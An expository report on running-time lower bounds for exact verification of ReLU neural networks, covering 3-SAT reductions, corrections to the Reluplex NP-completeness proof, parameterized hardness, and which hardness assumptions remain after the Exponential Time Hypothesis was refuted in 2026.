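# Running-time lower bounds for exact verification of ReLU neural networks, before and after the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis

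## The verification question and what a lower bound on it says

Exact verification of a neural network, also called complete verification, is the problem of deciding whether the network has a stated property on every input in a given region. A common example is checking that an image classifier keeps its label when the pixels change slightly. Testing can find violations but usually can't rule them out, because the region usually contains infinitely many inputs. An exact verifier must answer correctly for every network and every region.

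Every known exact verifier for networks of rectified linear units (ReLUs) takes exponential time in the worst case. A running-time lower bound is a theorem that no algorithm can solve a problem within a given time. The bounds for verification are conditional. Each assumes a conjecture that some other problem is hard, and shows that a fast verifier would solve that problem faster than the conjecture allows. The strongest bounds relied on the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a 1999 conjecture that was refuted in October 2026.

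### ReLU networks and activation patterns

A ReLU network computes a function f from d real inputs to one or more real outputs. It has ℓ layers, of which the first ℓ − 1 are hidden layers and the last is the output layer. A neuron in a hidden layer forms a weighted sum of the previous layer's values, adds a constant called the bias, and outputs max(0, z), where z is the result. The output layer also forms weighted sums and adds biases, but it leaves negative numbers as they are. With one hidden layer (ℓ = 2) the whole function is

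f(x) = W₂ · max(0, W₁x + b₁) + b₂,

where W₁ and W₂ hold the weights, b₁ and b₂ hold the biases, and the maximum applies to each component separately. The width w is the number of neurons in the largest hidden layer, and H is the number of hidden neurons in all. N is the number of bits needed to write down the network and the property, with every weight and bias a rational number. Authors count layers differently, and some include the inputs as a layer of their own.

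Bollig (2026), in *Verification of Neural Networks*, gives a network small enough to work by hand. It has two inputs, one hidden layer of three neurons and one output:

- h₁ = max(0, x₁ − x₂)
- h₂ = max(0, x₂)
- h₃ = max(0, −x₂)
- f(x₁, x₂) = h₁ + h₂ − h₃

On the input (3, 1) the hidden neurons output 2, 1 and 0, so f = 3. On (−5, −2) they output 0, 0 and 2, so f = −2. The network always outputs the larger of x₁ and x₂, because h₂ − h₃ equals x₂ and h₁ adds x₁ − x₂ when x₁ is larger.

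The activation pattern of an input records which hidden neurons are positive on it. For (3, 1), the first two neurons are positive and the third is zero. Every input with this pattern has f = (x₁ − x₂) + x₂ = x₁, a linear formula with no maximum. In any ReLU network, inputs that share a pattern form a region with flat sides, and the output is linear on each region (a weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant). Three neurons would allow eight patterns, but x₂ and −x₂ cannot both be positive, and four patterns cover the plane except for the line x₂ = 0.

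### The question "does f(P) lie inside Q?"

*Complexity of Deciding Injectivity and Surjectivity of ReLU Neural Networks* (Froese, Grillo and Skutella, 2024) gives the usual form of the problem. Given a ReLU network f, a polyhedron P of network inputs and a polyhedron Q of network outputs, the task is to decide whether f(P) ⊆ Q. A polyhedron is the set of points that satisfy finitely many linear inequalities. A counterexample is a point x in P for which f(x) is outside Q.

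Local robustness is a special case. Suppose a classifier has one output per label, predicts the label with the largest output, and assigns label c to the input x₀. Let P be the box of all inputs that differ from x₀ by at most ε in each coordinate, which takes 2d inequalities to describe. Let Q be the set of output vectors y with y_c ≥ y_j for every other label j. Then f(P) ⊆ Q means that the classifier predicts c throughout the box, except possibly where outputs tie. Other distances also work if the points within ε of x₀ form a polyhedron. Bollig uses the Manhattan distance, which adds up the absolute changes in all the coordinates, and asks for robustness around every input in a set rather than just one. Euclidean distance doesn't fit this form because it gives a round ball, which is not a polyhedron.

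Many practical tools do not verify networks exactly. Interval bound propagation, for instance, pushes a range of possible values through the network layer by layer. These ranges can be too wide for the tool to confirm a property that holds. A lower bound for exact verification does not apply to tools that may leave such a property unconfirmed.

### Checking every activation pattern

The basic exact method rests on the fact that f is linear once the activation pattern is fixed. It goes as follows.

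1. Choose a pattern. For each neuron in the first hidden layer that the pattern marks as positive, add the inequality z ≥ 0 and replace the neuron by z. For each of the others, add z ≤ 0 and replace the neuron by 0. (At z = 0 both replacements give 0, so it does no harm that the two cases overlap.)
2. The values in the first hidden layer are now linear in x, and so are the sums that enter the second. Treat the second layer in the same way, and continue to the output.
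3. The result is a list of linear inequalities for the region and a linear formula for f on it. For each inequality v·y ≤ u in the description of Q, find the maximum of v·f(x) over the part of the region inside P.
4. If a maximum exceeds u, the property fails and the maximising x is a counterexample. If no pattern yields one, the property holds.

Step 3 is a linear program, which means it maximizes a linear expression under linear inequalities. Linear programs can be solved in polynomial time. There are at most 2^H patterns, so the whole method runs in time at most 2^H times a polynomial in N.

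We can check whether the earlier three-neuron network satisfies f ≤ 1.5 throughout P, where P is given by 0 ≤ x₁ ≤ 2 and 1 ≤ x₂ ≤ 2. Since x₂ is at least 1, the second neuron is always positive and the third is always zero. Only the first is unstable, meaning that it is positive at some points of P and zero at others, so two patterns remain. Where x₁ ≥ x₂, the formula is f = x₁, and the linear program finds a maximum of 2. The point (2, 1) attains this maximum and is a counterexample. Proving f ≤ 2 instead would require checking the other pattern too. There f = x₂, which also has a maximum of 2, so the two linear programs together would prove the property.

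Each further unstable neuron can double the work. At H = 100 there are about 1.3 × 10^30 patterns, and a computer that solved a billion linear programs a second would need about 40 trillion years to check them all. Practical verifiers use branch and bound to discard many patterns at once, but nobody has shown that this avoids exponential time on every network.

### Finding a counterexample and proving there is none

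Checking a proposed counterexample x is much easier than finding one. An algorithm can run the network on x and test whether x lies in P and f(x) lies outside Q. Problems of this sort belong to the class NP, which consists of yes-or-no problems in which every "yes" has a certificate of polynomial length that an algorithm can check in polynomial time.

Inputs are real numbers, however, so a counterexample might need a vast number of digits. An earlier proof by Guy Katz and colleagues, who developed the verifier Reluplex, overlooked this. In *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, Sälzer and Lange (2022) fixed the proof by guessing which linear piece each neuron uses, instead of guessing the input, and then solving a linear program. For a ReLU network, the guess is an activation pattern with one bit per neuron. By a standard theorem, a linear program with rational coefficients that has an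 optimal solution has one of polynomial length, so whenever a counterexample exists, there is one of polynomial length.

Certifying that a network is robust is the opposite question, with "yes" and "no" exchanged, and it belongs to coNP, where "no" answers have short certificates. Nobody knows a type of short certificate that every robust network has, and if one exists, then NP = coNP, which few researchers expect. Bollig's notes contain proofs that finding a counterexample is NP-complete and certifying robustness is coNP-complete, both for a somewhat wider family of specifications. (A problem is NP-complete if it is in NP and every problem in NP translates into it in polynomial time.) A deterministic algorithm for either question also answers the other when its output is reversed, so a lower bound on the running time of finding counterexamples is also a lower bound for certifying robustness.

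### 3-SAT, reductions and the size of the exponent

The standard source of hardness is 3-SAT. An instance is a Boolean formula with n variables, each true or false, and m clauses. A clause joins at most three literals by "or", where a literal is a variable or its negation, and the formula joins the clauses by "and". The question is whether some assignment makes the whole formula true. One of Bollig's examples has n = 4 and m = 3:

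(X₁ ∨ X₂ ∨ X₃) ∧ (¬X₁ ∨ X₂ ∨ ¬X₃) ∧ (¬X₂ ∨ X₃ ∨ X₄)

Setting X₂ and X₃ to true satisfies all three clauses, whatever the values of the other two variables. Ten of the sixteen assignments satisfy all three. The obvious algorithm tries all 2^n assignments, much as the method above tries all 2^H activation patterns.

A reduction from 3-SAT to verification is a polynomial-time procedure that turns any formula into a network f and polyhedra P and Q, such that a counterexample exists exactly when the formula is satisfiable. A fast verifier could then be used to solve 3-SAT quickly, by translating the formula and running the verifier on the result. So if 3-SAT is hard, verification must be hard as well. A translation from verification into 3-SAT would give an algorithm for verification, but would not show that verification is hard.

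3-SAT is NP-complete, so a reduction from it shows that exact verification has no polynomial-time algorithm unless P = NP, where P is the class of problems solvable in polynomial time. This doesn't determine how much time verification needs. For a network with H = 400 hidden neurons, an algorithm that takes 2^√H steps needs 2^20, about a million, which a computer can finish in a moment, while one that takes 2^H steps needs roughly 10^120, which is infeasible for any computer. Neither running time is polynomial, so P ≠ NP is compatible with both. *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) notes that the assumption P ≠ NP excludes polynomial time for NP-complete problems but leaves open how quickly algorithms can solve them.

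Ruling out a running time of 2^√H requires a stronger assumption that specifies a running time. Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed one in 1999, and it was the usual choice for decades.

> The **Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH)** is the claim that, for some constant c > 0, no deterministic algorithm solves 3-SAT on n variables in time 2^(cn) times a polynomial in the length of the formula.

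ETH was compatible with an algorithm that takes 1.1^n steps, because 1.1^n is 2^(0.1375n) and the constant c could be smaller than 0.1375. It ruled out 2^√n, 2^(n/log n), and every other running time of the form 2^(o(n)), where o(n) is an exponent that eventually falls below every fixed fraction of n. In October 2026 OpenAI published a 2^(o(n)) algorithm, and Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) also gives one, so ETH is false. The new algorithms are far from polynomial, so NP-completeness results and everything that follows from P ≠ NP are unaffected.

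### Parameters: Vertex Cover and Clique

H and N measure the size of the whole instance. A network may be large in one respect and small in another, for example with thousands of neurons but only three inputs. We can then ask whether the running time can be exponential in the small quantity alone. Researchers call such a quantity a parameter and write k for it. Molter (2026), in *Running-Time Lower Bounds under FPT ≠ W[1]*, illustrates the two possible answers with two graph problems. Let v be the number of vertices.

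In Vertex Cover, the task is to choose k vertices so that every edge has at least one chosen endpoint. An algorithm can pick any uncovered edge, try each of its two endpoints, since at least one must be in the solution, and repeat. It stops after k choices, so there are at most 2^k branches, with polynomial work in each. In Clique, the task is to find k vertices that are all joined to one another. The simple method tries every set of k vertices, of which there are up to v^k in a graph with v vertices. With v = 1,000 and k = 10, Vertex Cover needs at most 1,024 branches, while Clique has about 2.6 × 10^23 sets to try.

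A problem is fixed-parameter tractable (FPT) if some algorithm solves it in time F(k) times a fixed polynomial of the input length, where F can be any computable function. Vertex Cover is FPT. The class XP is larger and contains the problems that take polynomial time for each fixed k, even if the degree rises with k, as in the v^k method for Clique. A problem is W[1]-hard if Clique reduces to it with a new parameter that depends only on the old one. An FPT algorithm for a W[1]-hard problem would therefore give one for Clique. The conjecture that Clique has no such algorithm is called FPT ≠ W[1], and Molter compares its role to that of P ≠ NP. ETH implies this conjecture, but the converse is not known, so the refutation of ETH leaves the conjecture open.

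Like NP-hardness, W[1]-hardness does not fix an exact exponent. By itself, it does not exclude a v^√k algorithm for Clique. ETH excluded every running time of the form F(k) · v^(o(k)), including this one. That bound now follows from the k × k Clique Hypothesis, a separate conjecture about finding cliques in a graph whose vertices are arranged in a square grid.

Exact verification is FPT with respect to H, because the pattern-by-pattern method takes 2^H times a polynomial. Sälzer and Lange point out that the problem is therefore polynomial when the number of ReLUs is bounded. The number of inputs d behaves more like the k in Clique. Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2026), in *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification*, list only the patterns that occur on full-dimensional regions and decide f(P) ⊆ Q in time w^((ℓ−1)d) times a polynomial in N. For two inputs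 and one hidden layer of 1,000 neurons, there are at most 500,501 such regions, because 1,000 lines cut the plane into at most that many, compared with 2^1000 conceivable patterns. But because d is in the exponent of w, this running time puts the problem in XP for a fixed number of layers and does not show that it is FPT.

Deriving a lower bound for exact verification starts with a reduction from 3-SAT to a question about a ReLU network. The size of the resulting network, together with a hardness assumption that has not been refuted, determines which running times are excluded. The hard networks may look nothing like the ones people use, so one must check separately whether the problem stays hard for networks that have few inputs, have few layers, or are narrow. The last step is to compare the bound with what real verifiers achieve.

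## Turning a 3-SAT formula into a robustness question about a ReLU network

A reduction from 3-SAT usually gives the network one real-valued input x_i for each Boolean variable X_i, where 0 stands for false and 1 for true. The input region must be a polyhedron, and a polyhedron that contains two points also contains the line segment between them, so linear inequalities cannot allow both 0 and 1 while excluding ½. An input of ½ makes X_i and ¬X_i both half true, which can make an unsatisfiable formula appear satisfiable. The network itself therefore has to detect inputs strictly between 0 and 1.

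Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, used a reduction of this kind to show that verification is NP-complete. Sälzer and Lange (2021), in *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks*, found and corrected mistakes in the proof. The construction below is this report's own simplified version of theirs, which uses one hidden layer and leads directly to a question about local robustness.

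### Building the network

Take a formula with n variables and m clauses, and let x be a point of the cube [0,1]^n. At this point the literal X_i has the value x_i, and the literal ¬X_i has the value 1 − x_i. Define

g(x) = Σ_C max(0, 1 − sum of the literal values in C) + Σ_i min(x_i, 1 − x_i),

where C runs over the clauses and i over the variables.

When every x_i is 0 or 1, the second sum is zero. Each clause adds 1 to the first sum if all its literals are false and 0 otherwise, so g counts the unsatisfied clauses. For other inputs, min(x_i, 1 − x_i) is the distance from x_i to the nearer of 0 and 1, which penalizes non-Boolean values. Without this penalty, g would be 0 at (½, …, ½) for every formula whose clauses all have at least two literals.

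A ReLU network can compute the charge because, for x_i between 0 and 1,

min(x_i, 1 − x_i) = x_i − max(0, 2x_i − 1).

The expression x_i − max(0, 2x_i − 1) equals x_i when x_i ≤ ½, because the maximum is then 0. When x_i > ½, the maximum is 2x_i − 1, so the expression equals 1 − x_i. The whole network then takes five steps to write down.

1. Delete repeated literals within each clause.
2. For each clause, add a neuron that computes its term in the first sum. The weight on x_i is −1 if the clause contains X_i and +1 if it contains ¬X_i, and the bias is 1 minus the number of negated literals.
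3. For each variable, add a neuron max(0, 2x_i − 1).
4. Add one neuron max(0, x₁ + … + x_n). The sum is never negative on the cube, so the maximum leaves it unchanged.
5. In the output layer, add the clause neurons and the sum neuron, and subtract the variable neurons.

This network has d = n inputs and one hidden layer (ℓ = 2) with H = n + m + 1 neurons, or s + 1 in terms of the formula size s = n + m. Its width w is also H. At most 4m + 3n + 1 of its weights are nonzero, so an algorithm can construct it in polynomial time. For 100 variables and 400 clauses, the network has 501 hidden neurons and at most 1,901 nonzero weights.

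### Why the minimum is either 0 or at least 1

The minimum of g over the cube is 0 if the formula is satisfiable and at least 1 if it is not.

Suppose first that some assignment satisfies the formula. At the matching corner of the cube, every clause is true, so g = 0. Neither sum can be negative on the cube, so 0 is the minimum of g there.

Now suppose that the formula is unsatisfiable, and take any point x of the cube. Round each coordinate to the nearer of 0 and 1 (½ can go either way) and call the result r. Let δ_i be the distance between x_i and r_i, which equals min(x_i, 1 − x_i). Since no assignment satisfies the formula, some clause C is false at r. Every literal in C has the value 0 at r. Moving from r to x changes the literal's variable by δ_i, so at x the literal has the value δ_i. The neuron for C therefore outputs at least

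1 − (sum of δ_i over the variables in C).

The second sum in g is the total of δ_i over all variables, which is at least the total over the variables in C. Adding the two lower bounds gives g(x) ≥ 1.

The last comparison works only if no variable appears twice in C. A false clause cannot contain both X_i and ¬X_i, but it could contain X_i twice, so the first step deletes repetitions. Without that step, the comparison fails for the unsatisfiable formula (X₁ ∨ X₁ ∨ X₁) ∧ (¬X₁ ∨ ¬X₁ ∨ ¬X₁). At x₁ = 1/3, the literal values add up to 1 in the first clause and 2 in the second, so both clause neurons output 0 and g is only 1/3. After the deletion, the formula is X₁ ∧ ¬X₁, and the outputs of its two clause neurons always add up to 1.

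The proof also works for clauses of any length. Each clause becomes one neuron with one weight per literal, so n + m + 1 hidden neurons are enough for general satisfiability too. This is useful because some hardness assumptions concern formulas with long clauses.

The proof also shows that rounding any point x where g(x) is below 1 gives an assignment that satisfies the formula, because a false clause would make g(x) at least 1.

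### A worked example

Consider the formula

(X₁ ∨ X₂ ∨ X₃) ∧ (¬X₁ ∨ ¬X₂ ∨ X₃),

with n = 3 and m = 2. The network has six hidden neurons:

- h₁ = max(0, 1 − x₁ − x₂ − x₃), for the first clause
- h₂ = max(0, x₁ + x₂ − x₃ − 1), for the second clause
- h₃ = max(0, 2x₁ − 1), h₄ = max(0, 2x₂ − 1) and h₅ = max(0, 2x₃ − 1), for the variables
- h₆ = max(0, x₁ + x₂ + x₃), for the sum

The output is g = h₁ + h₂ + h₆ − h₃ − h₄ − h₅.

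| Input | h₁ | h₂ | h₃ + h₄ + h₅ | h₆ | g |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| (0, 0, 0) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| (0.4, 0, 0) | 0.6 | 0 | 0 | 0.4 | 1 |
| (0.8, 0.1, 0) | 0.1 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| (½, ½, ½) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

The input (1, 0, 0) sets X₁ to true and the others to false, which satisfies both clauses and makes g equal 0. At (0, 0, 0) the first clause is false and g is 1. Raising x₁ to 0.4 makes the first clause partly true and lowers h₁ by 0.4, but h₆ rises by the same amount, so g stays at 1. Along this edge of the cube, g starts to fall only after x₁ passes ½, and it reaches ½ at x₁ = 0.75. At (0.8, 0.1, 0), which is not a corner, g is also below 1, and rounding gives (1, 0, 0) again.

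An unsatisfiable formula behaves differently. The four clauses

(X₁ ∨ X₂) ∧ (X₁ ∨ ¬X₂) ∧ (¬X₁ ∨ X₂) ∧ (¬X₁ ∨ ¬X₂)

cover every combination of signs, so each of the four assignments makes exactly one clause false and g is 1 at every corner of the square. At (½, ½) all the clause neurons output 0, but the charges for the two variables add up to 1. At (0.3, 0.8) the second clause contributes 0.5, the fourth 0.1 and the charges another 0.5, for a total of 1.1.

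### Reading the result as local robustness

We turn the network into a classifier with two labels by labelling an input "high" if g(x) > ½ and "low" otherwise. If the classifier needs one output per label, a second output with zero weights and a bias of ½ can represent "low". We choose the centre x₀ = (½, …, ½) and radius ½ in the maximum norm, which measures the distance between two inputs by their largest difference in any coordinate. The inputs within this radius of x₀ are exactly the points of the cube.

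At the centre, the charges alone add up to n/2. Formulas with one variable are trivial, so we can assume n ≥ 2. The sum is then at least 1, and the centre has the label "high". If the formula is unsatisfiable, g is at least 1 throughout the cube and the label never changes. If an assignment satisfies the formula, the matching corner has the label "low". The network is therefore robust at x₀ exactly when the formula is unsatisfiable.

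Because of the gap between 0 and 1, any number strictly between them works as the threshold, and the treatment of ties does not matter. The question has the form f(P) ⊆ Q, where P is the cube and Q is the half-line y ≥ ½.

An exact verifier can decide any 3-SAT formula by checking a network with s + 1 hidden neurons. This reduction uses no unproved assumption about how hard 3-SAT is. If P ≠ NP, it follows that no exact verifier runs in polynomial time. Similarly, any lower bound assumed for the running time of 3-SAT in terms of s gives almost the same lower bound for verification in terms of H.

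One might object that a radius of ½ is unrealistic. If the inputs were pixels, it would allow a mid-grey image to turn into any other image, while practical robustness checks allow only small changes. Rescaling the inputs answers this. For a centre with coordinates t_i and any radius ε > 0, replace x_i in every hidden neuron by

½ + (x_i − t_i)/(2ε).

This maps the small box around the new centre onto the cube and changes only the weights and biases. For ε = 0.01, it makes the hidden layer's weights 50 times larger. So exact verification stays hard for every fixed radius, however small, if the weights can be large enough.

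*Robustness Verification in Neural Networks* (Wurm, 2024) defines classification robustness in the same way and proves that deciding it is in coNP for ReLU networks and the maximum norm. The certificate for a failure is again an activation pattern and the output condition that fails. With the reduction, this makes local robustness coNP-complete even for networks with one hidden layer.

Wurm's membership proof does not work for Euclidean distance, where the region is not a polyhedron, but the problem is still hard. A Euclidean ball of radius n/2 around x₀ contains the cube, and an extra hidden layer can map the ball onto the cube by clipping each coordinate to the range from 0 to 1, computed as max(0, x_i) − max(0, x_i − 1). The original network then takes the clipped coordinates as input. This adds 2n neurons and one layer. Wurm uses the same idea, with n additional layers, to transfer hardness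 from one distance to another.

### Two flaws in the 2017 proof

Katz and colleagues built the verifier Reluplex by extending the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear programs, to handle ReLUs. They tested it on 45 networks, each with 300 ReLU neurons, from a prototype collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. The NP-completeness proof, in an appendix, explains why the tool's worst-case performance must be poor.

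Their reduction computes, for each clause,

1 − max(0, 1 − sum of the literal values).

For Boolean inputs this is 1 if the clause is true and 0 if it is false. The network adds up these values, and the output condition requires a total of m. To keep the inputs near 0 and 1, the network also computes a test value for each variable x,

max(0, ε − x) + max(0, x − 1 + ε),

where ε is a small positive number. Katz and colleagues required the test value to lie between 0 and ε, and stated that an x between 0 and 1 meets this condition only if it is within ε of either end.

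In fact, every x between 0 and 1 meets the condition. The test value is ε at x = 0 and x = 1 and falls to 0 in between. Sälzer and Lange give x = 2ε as a counterexample, with test value 0. If every input is ½, the three literals in each clause add up to 1.5, every clause value is 1, and the total is m, as required. This works for any formula, so the network would classify unsatisfiable formulas as satisfiable.

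As Sälzer and Lange note, Katz and colleagues corrected the lower-bound proof in an extended version of their paper. It is enough to require a test value between ε/2 and ε, because the test value is at least ε/2 only when x is within ε/2 of 0 or 1. The inputs are then nearly Boolean, so the condition on the clause total must allow for small errors. If ε were too large, the condition could hold even when a clause is false, so ε must be less than 2/(m + 3).

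Sälzer and Lange chose a different test value,

max(0, ½ − x) + max(0, x − ½) − ½,

and required it to be exactly 0. The two maxima add up to the distance between x and ½, so among all real numbers only 0 and 1 pass. This removes ε from the proof, and the clause total can be exactly m again.

The proof of the upper bound, that the problem is in NP, was flawed because it did not limit the length of a counterexample. Sälzer and Lange avoided this gap by guessing an activation pattern instead. They note that the extended version of the Reluplex paper still contains the flaw.

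Sälzer and Lange also criticize a proof by Ruan and colleagues that uses the sign of a real number to represent a truth value. The signs of two numbers do not always determine the sign of their sum. For example, −3 and −1 are both negative, but adding 2 to each gives −1 and 1. Real inputs can therefore satisfy the network's conditions without matching any satisfying assignment. Sälzer and Lange questioned whether either published proof had established that the problem is NP-complete, but they saw no reason to doubt the result itself.

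### One output instead of many

The corrected reductions have n + 1 outputs, one for each variable's test and one for the clauses. Sälzer and Lange also combine everything into a single output. On the cube, their network computes

y = Σ_i [max(0, ½ − x_i) + max(0, x_i − ½)] − Σ_C max(0, 1 − sum of the literal values in C),

and the question is whether y = n/2 at some point. The bracket is the distance from x_i to ½, which equals ½ − min(x_i, 1 − x_i). It follows that y = n/2 − g(x), so the simplified network computes the same function up to a sign and a constant. It saves n − 1 neurons by using one neuron for the sum of the inputs.

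| Reduction | ReLU neurons | Outputs | Condition that reveals a satisfiable formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Katz and colleagues, corrected | 2n + m | n + 1 | every test value is between ε/2 and ε, and the clause total is at least m(1 − ε/2) |
| Sälzer and Lange, general | 2n + m | n + 1 | every test value is 0, and the clause total is m |
| Sälzer and Lange, one output | 2n + m | 1 | y = n/2 |
| Simplified version | n + m + 1 | 1 | g(x) ≤ ½ |

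The condition y = n/2 is equivalent to g(x) = 0. It works without the gap, even when a clause repeats a literal, as (X₀ ∨ X₁ ∨ X₁) does in an example from the 2021 paper. But y never exceeds n/2 on the cube, so the safe outputs are those with y < n/2, and this strict inequality does not define a polyhedron Q in the usual sense. The gap allows a non-strict inequality instead.

This difference may explain a disagreement in the literature. Froese and colleagues say that the case of one hidden layer and one output was open before their proof. That is hard to reconcile with the theorem Sälzer and Lange had already published, unless the exact form of the output condition matters.

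Froese and colleagues start from the problem of dividing a graph's vertices into two groups so that the edges between the groups have a positive total weight. Each edge's weight is a positive or negative integer. Their network has one input per vertex. For each edge, two hidden neurons together compute |x_i − x_j|, the distance between the inputs for its endpoints. The output is the sum of these distances, each multiplied by its edge's weight. If the inputs are 1 for one group and 0 for the other, the output is the total weight between the groups. They prove that the output is positive for some input exactly when such a division exists.

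Because this network has no biases, multiplying an input by a positive number multiplies the output by the same number. So if the output is positive anywhere, it is also positive at points arbitrarily close to the origin. Biases can shift this behavior from the origin to any other point, so the problem is hard for every fixed input region that contains an open set. Froese and colleagues conclude that the difficulty comes from the ReLU layer, not the choice of region. The rescaled 3-SAT network shows hardness only for boxes, unless one adds a clipping layer.

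### Networks with very few distinct weights

Apart from the threshold, all weights and biases in the simplified version are small whole numbers, and the first networks of Sälzer and Lange use −1, 0, ½ and 1. A trained network is unlikely to contain exactly these values. Sälzer and Lange raise this objection themselves and show that hardness does not depend on these values, because for any positive rational numbers a and b, verification is NP-hard for networks in which every weight and bias is −a, 0 or b.

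Their network for this result represents true by 1/a and false by −b/a². It checks each input x with

b − a · max(0, −ax) − a · max(0, bx),

which is 0 only at those two values. Each variable also has a second input, which the output conditions force to be the negative of the first, so that the network can evaluate a negated literal without a new weight. Other constants come from multiplying by −a repeatedly in successive layers. The network therefore has 2n inputs and ℓ = 7 layers (eight in their count, which includes the inputs). It is separate from the network with one hidden layer, so the two theorems do not show that both restrictions can hold at once. If the conditions on the inputs may involve several inputs together, even the two values −a and a are enough.

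Another variant limits each ReLU neuron to a single input. The neurons only test whether the inputs are Boolean, and each clause becomes a linear condition on the outputs that its literal values add up to at least 1. The proof needs a small correction because it allows all real inputs and requires only that the test values add up to 0. For example, the inputs −0.3 and 0.3 have test values 0.3 and −0.3, which cancel although neither input is Boolean. Restricting each input to [0, 1] fixes this, because no test value is then positive and they cannot cancel.

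All the 3-SAT constructions have at least one input per variable, so the number of inputs d grows with the formula. They therefore don't show whether verification is hard for networks with few inputs, which requires a reduction from Clique.

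## Which hardness assumption to use now that the Exponential Time Hypothesis is false

The reduction from 3-SAT gives a running-time lower bound for exact verification only under a hardness assumption. The usual assumption was ETH, which implies three conjectures that are still open: the Satisfiability Hypothesis, the k × k Clique Hypothesis and FPT ≠ W[1]. Any of them can now support lower bounds, but each preserves a different part of the lower bounds that followed from ETH.

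### The two refutations

OpenAI and Anthropic each announced on 26 October 2026 that an AI model had disproved ETH (AFP, *Shock, vindication, regret*, 2026). The companies worked independently. Anthropic says an internal Claude research model found the core of the company's algorithm on 16 October, using 14 million output tokens and no human input. OpenAI's paper is dated 17 October.

Both algorithms are deterministic. For any fixed k, they count the satisfying assignments of a formula with at most k literals per clause in time

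2^(O(n log log n / √log n))

times a polynomial in the length of the formula. A formula is satisfiable exactly when the count is positive, so the algorithms also decide 3-SAT. The ratio log log n / √log n tends to 0 as n grows. The exponent therefore falls below cn for every constant c > 0 once n is large enough, which contradicts ETH.

Both companies formalized their results in Lean, a program that checks every step of a proof. OpenAI's Lean proof covers a slightly weaker bound. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider checked the formal statement and found that it correctly expresses a subexponential running time, which is enough to refute ETH. *Asymptotic Spectral Geometry and the Complexity of Tensors* (2026) has since derived the refutation again with different constructions.

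Russell Impagliazzo, who co-proposed ETH, called OpenAI's first version of the proof completely unreadable, according to a Chinese news report (许, 2026, *OpenAI用AI反驳了支撑计算机科学近30年的基础性假设*). He, Ramamohan Paturi and Ryan Williams helped to prepare a clearer version before the release. Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali then posted simpler proofs that don't reach the best bound. In *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Computational Complexity, 2026), the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow recommends starting with O'Donnell's.

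### How the algorithms avoid trying every assignment

OpenAI's paper contains two methods. The one in the main text uses interpolation, which reconstructs a polynomial from a few of its values. *Limits and Constants of OpenAI's Claimed ETH Refutation* (Dias and Lima, 2026) explains it roughly as follows.

1. Give each clause a score of 1 if an assignment satisfies it and 0 if not, and multiply the scores of all the clauses. The sum of these products over all 2^n assignments is the number of satisfying assignments.
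2. Introduce a number T, and in some clauses replace a variable by a mixture such as (1 − T)x₂ + Tx₃. At T = 0 the formula is unchanged. At T = 1 the mixture is x₃, and the clause has lost its link to x₂.
3. Choose the mixtures so that at certain values of T the variables split into groups. Each clause then depends on the variables of one group and on a few sums taken over the other groups. For every combination of values of these sums, count within each group separately and multiply.
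4. The total is a polynomial in T. Compute its value and some of its derivatives at the chosen values of T, reconstruct the polynomial, and evaluate it at T = 0.

Dias and Lima illustrate this with (X₁ ∨ X₂) ∧ (X₂ ∨ X₃), which has five satisfying assignments. The clauses share X₂, so we can't count their solutions separately. If we replace x₂ by the mixture in the second clause only, the total becomes 5 − 2T. At T = 1 the second clause depends on X₃ alone, so the formula splits into X₁ ∨ X₂, with three solutions, and X₃, with one, for a total of 3 × 1 = 3. The slope is −2, so going back to T = 0 adds 2 and gives 5.

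Splitting a large formula takes many cuts, and more cuts mean a polynomial of higher degree and more derivatives to compute. OpenAI's construction balances these effects by using groups whose share of the variables shrinks toward zero, but only about as fast as (log log n)²/√log n. The resulting exponent is n(log log n)²/√log n, slightly worse than the bound above.

The better bound comes from tensor networks. The network has a vertex for each clause and each variable, and an edge wherever a variable occurs in a clause. Each edge carries a bit, and each vertex has a table indexed by the bits on its edges. A clause's table has a 1 where the bits satisfy the clause and a 0 elsewhere. A variable's table has a 1 where all the bits are equal and a 0 elsewhere. Contracting the network means multiplying the matching table entries for each setting of the edges and adding up the products. If every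 variable occurs in some clause, the result is again the number of satisfying assignments. OpenAI's theorem, restated in *Simulating Nondeterministic Turing Machines in Subexponential Deterministic Time* (2026), shows that a network with E edges can be contracted in time 2^(O(E/√log E)) times a polynomial if no vertex has more than E^(9/10) edges.

Anthropic's algorithm also contracts a network, in which every two of K nodes share a string of bits. *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (Majdoddin, 2026) describes the recursion. The algorithm rewrites the condition that both ends of each edge agree as a sum of terms with plus and minus signs, chosen so that each term takes little computation to contract in its own order. It then merges groups of nodes and repeats. Each level of the recursion squares the number of nodes and multiplies the exponent per bit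 by about 1/√2. Reaching K nodes takes about log log K levels, so the exponent per bit is multiplied by about (1/√2)^(log log K) = 1/√log K in total, which gives the square root in the running time. The factor log log n arises because the algorithm must first split a formula with many clauses into formulas with fewer.

### SETH falls too, and P versus NP stays open

The Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis (SETH) was the claim that for every ε > 0 there is a k such that no algorithm solves k-SAT in time 2^((1−ε)n), where k-SAT allows up to k literals per clause. The new algorithms solve k-SAT in time 2^(o(n)) for every fixed k, so SETH is also false.

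This argument doesn't apply to formulas with arbitrarily long clauses. Brunner and colleagues point out that a related hypothesis by Marek Cygan and others is still open. Under this hypothesis, satisfiability with n variables and m clauses of any length has no algorithm that runs in time 2^((1−ε)n) times a polynomial in m. But nobody knows how to reduce a formula with long clauses to formulas with few clauses, so the hypothesis doesn't lead to the usual lower bounds for other problems.

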